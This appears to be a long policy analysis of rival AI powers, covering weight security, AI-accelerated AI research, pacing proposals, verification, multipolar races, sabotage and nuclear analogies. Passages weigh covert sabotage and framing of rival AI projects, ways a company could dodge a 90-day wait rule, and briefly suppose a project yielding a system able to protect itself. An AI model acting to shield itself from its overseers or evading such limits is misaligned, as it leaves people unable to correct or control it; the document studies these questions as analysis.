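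The committee chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove, and say that models are harder to trace because companies can adapt and rename them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times, reports that Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven. A wider ban seems unlikely for now, since Washington debated banning open weights in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

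The comparison with Huawei exaggerates the danger in a crisis, because Beijing cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded. It could withhold newer versions, and it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A hidden flaw or bias in a widely used model would be more serious, and the committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect one.

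### Protecting the weights

In 2024 RAND researchers defined five security levels for model weights. The first is enough to stop amateurs, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. More than two years later, IFP says that AI companies cannot prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. According to IAPS, one reason is that theft also harms national security and other companies, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it.

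RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that would meet the fifth level. They would keep parts of the system strictly separate, use one-way data links, and rely on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says developers could build them now with proven technology. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale version, less than a sixth of 1 per cent of Amazon's 2026 infrastructure budget.

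The main obstacle is that these data centres would be inconvenient to use. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They are also designed for running finished models. Training a new model involves many researchers who constantly change the software, so a company's newest and most valuable model would probably be kept somewhere less secure for its first months.

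Better protection of weights would help most in a crisis, when a government might mistake a theft for the start of a war. Its effect on the race is less certain, because it would make coming first more valuable but also make it safer for the leader to slow down. It could also make sabotage more likely, since a government that can't catch up by stealing weights has more reason to wreck its rival's project. A leader could reduce that risk by protecting its newest models and releasing older ones on a published schedule, so that rivals caught up in small, predictable steps. It would have to withhold any model with dangerous cyber skills, and those may soon be most of the models that rivals would want.

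## When AI does AI research

A rival that steals a model catches up once, and the leader can then pull ahead again. Automated AI research could make the leader pull ahead much faster, because each new model would help build the next. The size of this effect would depend on how much each model speeds up the development of its successor.

### How the loop works and what slows it

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, the extra work adds to the total research effort, and that effort yields better models.

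Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its AI software, and the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research because the easiest improvements have already been made. If the better models double the research the company can do, the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the one after that takes less than seven. Ten doublings would take under four years, and six of them would finish in the last year. People call this runaway acceleration an intelligence explosion. But if each doubling needed three times as much research as the one before, the second would take 18 months and the third 27.

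Researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model in which

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling the labour without adding chips raises the pace by only 46 per cent. The company's second doubling would then take 12.3 months, and there would be no explosion. If the better models quadrupled the labour instead, the pace would rise 2.1-fold, the second doubling would take 8.4 months, and there would be an explosion. Modest changes in quantities that nobody has measured well can therefore determine whether an explosion occurs.

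Research judgement determines how much a company gets from its chips. A system that can write a thousand experiments but run only ten has to choose the most useful ten and draw the right conclusions from them. If AI's judgement improved quickly, a shortage of chips would matter less.

Rendall and colleagues cite the philosophers David Chalmers and Toby Ord for the hypothesis of a self-reinforcing cycle. They also report a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

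They suggest that *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, may be one of the strongest replies. Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Chip makers, for example, have needed ever more researchers to keep doubling the density of their chips. He also argues that a process tends to move only as fast as its slowest step, and that physical limits eventually stop any exponential growth. Finally, he notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in what computers can do.

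The point about linear gains is the weakest, because a steady rise on a test can take a model from failing at a job to doing it better than anyone. The points about ideas and slow steps correspond to the 1.5 and the 0.55 in the example, so their strength depends on the true values of those numbers. Physical limits certainly exist, but they could lie well beyond superintelligence.

### What a six-month lead becomes

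Suppose one state reaches a threshold at which its research speeds up fivefold, and its rival reaches the same threshold six months later. The leader is still six calendar months ahead, but in those six months it has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old rate. The table shows where the two states stand a year after the leader crossed the threshold, under different assumptions.

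| What happens after the threshold | Gap, in months of progress at the old rate | Gap in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Both speed up fivefold | 30 | 6 |
| The leader speeds up fivefold, the rival threefold | 42 | 8 |
| Each starts at fivefold, and its pace doubles every six months | 87 | 6 |
| Each speeds up fivefold for six months, then returns to the old pace | 6 | 6 |
| Both speed up fivefold, but the rival steals the leader's best model after nine months | 0 | 0 |

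If the two countries follow the same path, the rival is always six months behind the leader, however large the gap in progress becomes. The leader's advantage is permanent only if the leader uses those six months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as wrecking the rival's AI programme, or if the rival has too few chips to match the leader's pace. In the second row, which shows what a chip shortage might do, the rival reaches the leader's month-six level ten months after the leader did, and its lag keeps growing.

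Thirty months of software progress would also not produce 30 months of weapons progress, because armed forces still have to build and test the weapons. This is one reason Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive without a single decisive moment. Cyberattack is the main exception, because a state can use a better model as soon as it has one. In AISI's tests, AI took about eight months to go from its first success on a small, weakly defended test network to breaking into a hardened one in every completed run, which suggests that a gap in AI capability could matter a lot in cyberattack.

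### How much AI already speeds up research

The best evidence about a leading company comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to three times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence METR found most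 informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through both better software and more training compute, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Later improvements are also harder to find, so Cotra suggests that researchers now work about ten times as fast.

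Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees with Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it, because people judge such effects badly. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting "base model" predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for 13 base models that the company has trained since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed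 these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

Pretraining accounts for only part of a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore does not mean that overall AI progress is seven times faster.

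*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a set of tests that measures research judgement more directly. The researchers gave models eight open-ended research problems of the kind that AI companies work on. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI system wrote and ran the code, so coding skill could not hide poor judgement. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

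Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, with wide uncertainty (1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If the trend continued and applied to real research, a country whose models were six months behind would get only a quarter as much from each research chip as the leader, and it would probably have fewer chips.

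But the best models' final scores, which don't account for how much computing the models used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good answer seems to be improving much faster than the quality of their best answers. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick, clear feedback, which real research often doesn't.

Deciding which problems deserve attention is harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for agreement among the researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below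 chance on TASTE*, 2026).

### Forecasts and the case for doubt

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

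The forecast relies heavily on METR's work at Anthropic, so the two are not independent evidence. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group has overestimated the pace of progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 per cent.

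Tadepalli challenges METR's figure of 80 per cent most directly. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had good reason to give them more chips. Counting those chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Anthropic might still have bought the chips because of AI, so part of their effect is arguably due to AI. But a company can move only so many chips from customers to research, and after that its research compute can grow only as fast as its chip purchases. Tadepalli's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a slowdown later than to deny the present speed-up.

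The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that large-scale reinforcement learning explains the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, perhaps because it adopted the same technique later. If so, its pace should settle at the new rate instead of continuing to climb. Epoch AI also found that an earlier acceleration in capabilities coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and that one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

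*gw's Shortform* (2026) gives a similar explanation for OpenAI's loss figures. It argues that the company had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare chips to use. Ord has also worried that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

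These doubts weaken the claim that the speed-up is self-reinforcing, but there is still evidence that AI is speeding up research substantially. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without an obvious shortage of chips rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow research later. Davidson therefore became much more inclined to expect full automation soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards.

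### What a faster loop does to stability

A government that fears AI-driven research will give its rival an irreversible lead will expect to lose more if the rival succeeds, and will think that success more likely. Both beliefs make the government more likely to launch a preventive attack. The faster AI research accelerates, the less time the government has to wait for better intelligence about its rival.

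The table suggests another reason to attack. If both countries would speed up equally, sabotage that halts the leader for six months lets the rival catch up, even when the leader is 30 months of progress ahead. Covert action with a modest effect could therefore look worthwhile. It would look best early, because a leader whose models had become very good at cybersecurity might be able to block it. The victim would lose an enormous amount of progress, and its response could be correspondingly severe. A rival with far fewer chips would gain less from the delay, since the leader could pull away again.

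**Crises.** AI progress inside a company is hard to see from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If invited experts with access to internal data can only place the speed-up between 1.3 and three, a foreign intelligence agency will struggle to do better.

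Public models are a poor guide too, because companies use stronger ones internally. The acceleration at Anthropic seems to have begun around October 2025, and METR's estimate appeared 13 months later. In a confrontation, a government might have to guess whether its rival had just crossed a threshold, and an honest denial would be hard to believe. The balance could also shift during the crisis. At five times the old speed, AI research would make about two months of progress in a crisis as long as the Cuban missile crisis.

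**Arms races.** In Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, restraint is harder to sustain when the finish is near and racing is tempting. Racing becomes more tempting if AI greatly speeds up AI research. At fivefold speed, coming second by six months could mean being 30 months of progress behind. There is also less time to catch cheating, since a secret project that took inspectors three months to uncover would have made 15 months of progress.

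### Proposals to slow the loop

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

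Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation for the leading companies. They would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The wait would matter more as research became faster. A 90-day wait would stretch a six-month development cycle to nine months, and a one-month cycle to four. However fast research became, a company could not use more than about four new generations of models a year in its own research with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day one. But the rule does not limit how much each generation improves, so a company could make bigger leaps. It could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, each just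 too weak to count as "much stronger".

The wait also uses up a lead quickly. A leader six months ahead would lose its lead if it waited 90 days after each of two generations and its rival never waited. If only the United States passed such a law, Washington would be betting that its lead was larger than that, or that China would slow down too.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an established company was asking for rules that would suit it. Assessments and resident evaluators do cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. The wait is harder to explain as regulatory capture, since it applies to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the plan's details, but it does not show that the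 danger is imaginary.

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a limit based on loss instead. Companies would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and listing drawbacks of the proposal. A limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning, so companies would push harder on that, even though it has safety problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train, then leap ahead when the limit was relaxed.

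Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models still improved about half as fast as the frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still give rivals up to twice as long to notice a breakthrough.

### What a rival could check

Satellites cannot show whether a company is waiting to use a finished model for research, because its chips keep running other work. Inspectors would have to learn when training ended and then confirm that nobody had used the model for research. The tamper-proof devices that Petrie and colleagues proposed could help in principle, if they recorded which model each chip ran and when. Even then, a model writing code for a customer looks much like one writing code to develop its successor. A ban on running the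 new model at all for 90 days would be easier to verify than a ban on research use, but companies would lose more revenue.

Loss is attractive for a treaty because it is a single number. But OpenAI measured it on its own private code, and scores depend on how text is divided into units, so China could not compare the figure with its own. The two sides could agree on a secret test set and run it under joint supervision, if hardware records proved that a company had submitted its best model. Either side could test open-weight base models without the other's permission.

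METR's work at Anthropic suggests how inspectors might handle secrets. METR saw a great deal and could publish its main conclusions even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers, and a rival state would want that information most of all. A joint team could likewise look at everything and report only whether a company had stayed within the limit. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit, so the team would need Chinese members, whom American companies would regard as potential spies.

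Tadepalli thinks the evidence favours restrictions on research compute. A rival could check these more easily than a limit on how companies use their models, because registered chips can be counted and devices on them could report how much computing went to each purpose. Like a cap on training compute, a cap on research compute would need frequent revision. If the efficiency that TasteVal measures kept doubling every three months, a fixed allowance of research chips would be as useful after a year as one 16 times larger is today.

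## What changes with three or more powers

A limit on research compute signed by only the United States and China would cover nearly everyone who can build frontier models today. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-state model on the grounds that, although the world has many powers, very few have the chips and talent to reach superintelligence. But Russia could start a nuclear war over a rival's AI project, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and private companies build the models. Only some of the results for two rivals still hold when these players are included.

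### More racers and more rivals to trust

In Abraham and colleagues' two-state model, a country that accelerates alone can raise its chance of reaching AGI first from 50 to 70 per cent. The simplest way to add more countries is to make each one's chance proportional to its speed. A 70 per cent chance then means that the accelerating country is 7/3 times as fast as its cautious rival. Among n countries, its chance of coming first is

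(7/3) ÷ (7/3 + n − 1)

compared with 1/n if it had stayed cautious. The last column of the table keeps the earlier payoffs (A is 10, B is 2, and everyone loses 2 if anyone accelerates) and assumes that rivals decide independently.

| Countries | Gain in the chance of coming first | Pairs that must verify each other | Confidence each needs in every rival's caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 1 | 80% |
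| 3 | 0.205 | 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.188 | 6 | 90% |

The temptation to race barely changes when there are more than two powers. A country that speeds up can take its extra chance of winning from more rivals, but it also has more rivals to beat. Trust becomes harder to sustain, because caution protects a country only if every rival is also cautious. If two rivals are each 80 per cent likely to hold back and decide independently, the chance that both do is only 64 per cent.

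More pairs of countries also mean more false alarms. If each pair has a 5 per cent chance a year of a false accusation that wrecks the agreement, the yearly risk is 5 per cent with two countries, 14 per cent with three and 26 per cent with four. But a cheat also has more inspectors to fool. If each rival has a 60 per cent chance of catching it, three rivals together have a 94 per cent chance. A joint inspectorate could keep the higher chance of detection and reduce the false alarms, if everyone trusted it.

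Monitoring also costs money. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that it can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Growing stocks of compute make a secret breakout faster, so in one example the pause can last only 18.9 months. A country with three rivals to watch would probably reach that limit sooner, unless other countries shared the cost of monitoring.

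A companion paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), studies competing companies instead. In an illustrative scenario, two labs put 11 per cent of their compute into making models more capable, three put in 50 per cent, and four put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each additional lab leaves every lab responsible for a smaller share. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the incentive to compete on speed peaks at three labs, much as in the table, although total risk still rises up to five labs, the most Gan tries. That version fits countries better, because each new superintelligence project is another place where people could lose control.

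Gan finds that when one of two labs slows down slightly, the other slows too. With three labs, the others slow only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whoever wins, and with four, more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. A country that slowed down to set an example would therefore be more likely to make others speed up if it had several rivals than if it had one.

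### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of a race among many teams is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. How much a team minds losing depends on "enmity". At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

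The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5. In the middle columns, capability varies between 0 and 1, so cutting corners can easily decide the race. In the last two columns, capability varies between 0 and 5, so skill matters more.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, range 1 | 5 teams, range 1 | 2 teams, range 5 | 5 teams, range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
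| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams a weak one is unlikely to win. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close, which is usually the case in a larger field.

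The leading AI companies are closest to the bottom row, since they publish test scores and watch each other's closely. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is safest, which conflicts with Kreps's case for openness. But their model contains no war, so it leaves out the main reason for openness, that a government unable to see a rival's progress may attack out of fear. They also advise teams to merge where they can, which is more realistic for companies than for rival governments.

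Experiments offer a little more evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that in a two-player race game, human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A three-way race normally has two players behind instead of one, so it might lead to more unsafe choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played a similar game in groups of three to five, and unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size. But some of the models lost track of the state of the game or miscalculated payoffs, so this result is weak evidence about how governments would behave.

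### Who gains when two rivals fight

A third country changes the case for sabotage more than the case for racing. If sabotage cuts the victim's speed to 3/7 of normal, the saboteur's chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 per cent when there are two equal countries. With three, it rises only from 33 to 41 per cent, and the bystander's chance rises just as much although it does nothing. Suppose coming first is worth 8 points more than coming second, and carrying out the sabotage loses the saboteur 1 point. Sabotage is then worthwhile with two countries, where the better chance of winning is worth 1.6 points on average, but not with three, where it is worth 0.6.

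In a race between two countries, a victim that sabotages its attacker in return restores the odds to 50–50. With three countries, retaliation leaves both the attacker and the victim worse off, because each then has a 23 per cent chance of winning and the bystander has 54 per cent. Root found that the United States and China would be stuck sabotaging each other, but that a strong third competitor would give both a reason to stop. No such competitor exists yet. If the United States and China wrecked each other's data centres, Russia would gain ground on them militarily but would not win the AI race.

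Having several powers also weakens MAIM, which relies on states being willing to sabotage a dangerous project. If several states fear the same project, each would prefer that another take the risk of stopping it, and all of them may wait too long.

However, covert sabotage is easier to get away with when there are more powers. Suppose that clues found after an attack implicate one country, and that such clues would appear 90 per cent of the time if it was guilty and 10 per cent of the time if another suspect was. If all suspects seemed equally likely before the clues were found, the probability that the accused is guilty is 90 per cent with two suspects and 69 per cent with five. If the real culprit could plant false clues half the time, the probability with two suspects would drop to 64 per cent, and few leaders would risk a war on those odds. A bystander that would benefit from a fight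 between its rivals also has a motive to start one by framing one of them.

More powers should make open attacks on AI projects less attractive, because the attacker bears the burden alone while the target's other rivals share the benefits. Covert attacks could become more or less common, depending on whether the saboteur's smaller gain outweighs its better chance of escaping blame.

### Deterring two enemies at once

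In Schelling's missile arithmetic, adding nuclear powers also raises the number of missiles each state needs for deterrence. If a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, two equal rivals are safe with 200 missiles each. If there are three states and each prepares for the other two to attack together, each needs 400, because 800 incoming missiles would destroy three-quarters of them. With four states, each needs 800. The world total rises from 400 missiles with two states to 1,200 with three and 3,200 with four, even though each state wants only the ability to retaliate.

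The calculation probably exaggerates the danger. Two partners that fired everything at a third state would have nothing left to deter each other, so each has good reason to let the other fire first. But militaries tend to plan for the worst case, and AI could make it easier for attackers to cooperate without either firing a missile. If two states each had a 60 per cent chance of finding a given submarine, pooling independent sensor data would raise the chance to 84 per cent. The chance of finding all four of an enemy's submarines would rise from 13 per cent to about 50 per cent.

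The United States, Russia and China already face a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up were key obstacles to extending the treaty. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and argue that treaties between two countries are no longer enough.

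Nuclear powers disagree about which countries an arms treaty should cover. The United States insists on including China, while Russia wants all of NATO's arsenal counted, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026). China resists a three-way treaty because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). France plans to enlarge its arsenal.

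If three powers each insisted on matching the other two combined, no treaty could satisfy them all. Even two of them could match the others combined only if the third had no forces. Secure retaliation is more achievable, because in Schelling's example three equal forces of 400 provide it for everyone.

When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, according to Blinova's (2026) article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. The statement does not limit any weapons. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers, but sees more room for agreements on AI in nuclear forces, where concern about the technology has already led to some cooperation.

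### Four kinds of player

In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three, by the count that Segal cites. For now, a limit on frontier development needs only American and Chinese consent. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if development spreads to more countries, more governments will have to agree, and that in a more multipolar world the two largest powers can no longer assume that their allies will follow.

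Russia is the clearest example of a nuclear state without frontier AI. It has little to give up in negotiations over AI, so its main source of influence is the harm it could do. It may also fear both the United States and China, so an agreement between them to advance together could frighten it more than a race in which each checked the other.

A middle power that can withhold chips or electricity can slow a state in an AI race without attacking it. It can also speed up both sides by selling to them. Hosting foreign compute can make a country a target, as the Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed.

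**Companies.** Segal expects technology firms to set technical and safety standards ahead of governments, and says they could cut weaker states off from models or data in a dispute. He quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may already exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. Companies can also break their government's promises. If an American commitment depended on six companies, each independently 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all six would comply is only 74 per cent, below the 80 per cent confidence China needs in the two-country example. In September 2026 five leading AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord committing them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and in the model the accord does not slow the race.

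### Proposals for stability among many

The most ambitious proposals try to give every state some power to halt AI development. Multi-sovereign deterrence would extend MAIM by moving most frontier compute to a few monitored sites under an international body, which could cut off members that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut the sites down remotely. As a last resort, states with the means could bomb the sites, so they would be built far from cities. France, Britain and the European Union would start the process by forming a coalition and announcing, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they would act to stop.

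The low threshold prevents a superpower and its friends from protecting a dangerous project, but it also lets a bloc with 30 per cent of the votes stop everyone's AI for unrelated reasons. Concentrating the world's compute would create very valuable targets, and a state that had kept some chips back would gain greatly from destroying them. The path to the arrangement is even less plausible. A French threat to strike American data centres is barely credible, because the harm from a war with the United States would far outweigh almost any benefit. The threat could also push Washington to harden its sites and move faster.

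Aarne and Petrie distinguish two less ambitious guarantees that verified AI hardware might support. The first would assure a set of major states that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among them. The second would assure states only that another state's AI projects will not threaten their sovereignty, especially their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance shifts. The second suits a world of many powers much better. Nobody could freeze the relative strength of a dozen countries, but Russia and Pakistan could both accept a richer, more technologically capable America if their missiles remained safe. This guarantee is hard to verify, however, because the same model that repairs software can help to attack a command system.

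A leading state could also restrain itself in ways that every rival can see. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists options such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave, using hardware that prevents models from having certain capabilities, and setting rules on who may use powerful AI inside government. One public commitment can reassure ten countries as easily as one, so the leading state does not need a separate agreement with each. But a government can rewrite its own rules, and the same evidence will not convince all ten countries.

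In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that no state can be confident of winning, because nobody knows which capabilities will come next or what rivals have built or stolen. He also thinks such confidence would be dangerous, because a state sure of defeat might take extreme measures. It might, for example, explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea off a rival's coast, which would wreck unprotected data centres without directly killing anyone.

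Drexler therefore recommends "cooperative stability". Rivals would verify limits on each other's weapons without exposing secret designs, look for arrangements that benefit all of them, and eventually use AI to mass-produce defensive weapons. They could begin with low-risk technical work while still competing, then make a "late pivot" towards cooperation as the dangers became clearer. He expects the necessary tools to arrive in a predictable order, with provably secure software first and defensive weapons at scale last.

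Drexler's reasoning implies that states should be more cautious when they have more rivals, because they face more uncertainty. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that teams with less information take fewer risks. But governments often respond to uncertainty by preparing for the worst, as the nuclear powers are doing now, and a government that expects no warning of a rival's breakthrough has a reason to attack early. Defensive weapons can also increase the danger, since Kent and Thaler found that a nationwide missile shield would generally make a first strike more tempting. With three powers, a shield that the United States built against China would also weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, even if Washington did not intend it. Drexler also expects the weapons that would make everyone safer to come last, after the years in which states are most likely to panic.

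## Does nuclear reasoning apply to AI?

Most of the ideas people use to think about rival AI powers come from nuclear strategy. The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither of two nuclear states can attack the other without suffering devastation in return. Critics say AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for these ideas to apply. Some of their objections hold up, but several compare AI with an oversimplified version of nuclear history.

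### A threat that expires

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, while MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first at all times. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The difference between nuclear retaliation and AI sabotage matters most when a government is unsure what its rival is doing. A submarine that can retaliate today can also retaliate next month, so the government loses little by waiting. A threat to sabotage an AI project can expire, because the project may produce a system that can protect itself. The government then has to act on weak evidence or risk losing the option.

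A defender of MAIM could answer that the superpowers also prepared to strike first. Mazarr concedes that both toyed with weapons and plans for a first strike, though he says their leaders always saw that a large nuclear attack would be futile. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin finds a wider gap between theory and practice. President Nixon signed the 1972 treaties that supposedly enshrined mutual vulnerability, but declassified records show that he wanted nuclear superiority and saw advantages in acting recklessly in a crisis. American spending on more accurate missiles after the treaties fits that ambition.

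America's alliances help explain why it wanted a nuclear edge. Soviet-led armies in Europe were stronger than NATO's, so the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if they invaded West Germany. That promise was hard to believe if keeping it meant losing American cities, and a nuclear edge made it more credible. Without that edge, Gavin argues, West Germany might have built its own bomb, which could have provoked a war with the Soviet Union.

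Even Schelling did not consistently recommend stability. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 he advised President Kennedy to plan for a "war of nerve", in which a few nuclear explosions would show American resolve and raise the risk for Moscow. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later described the plan's flaw as escalation. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to launch a full first strike instead.

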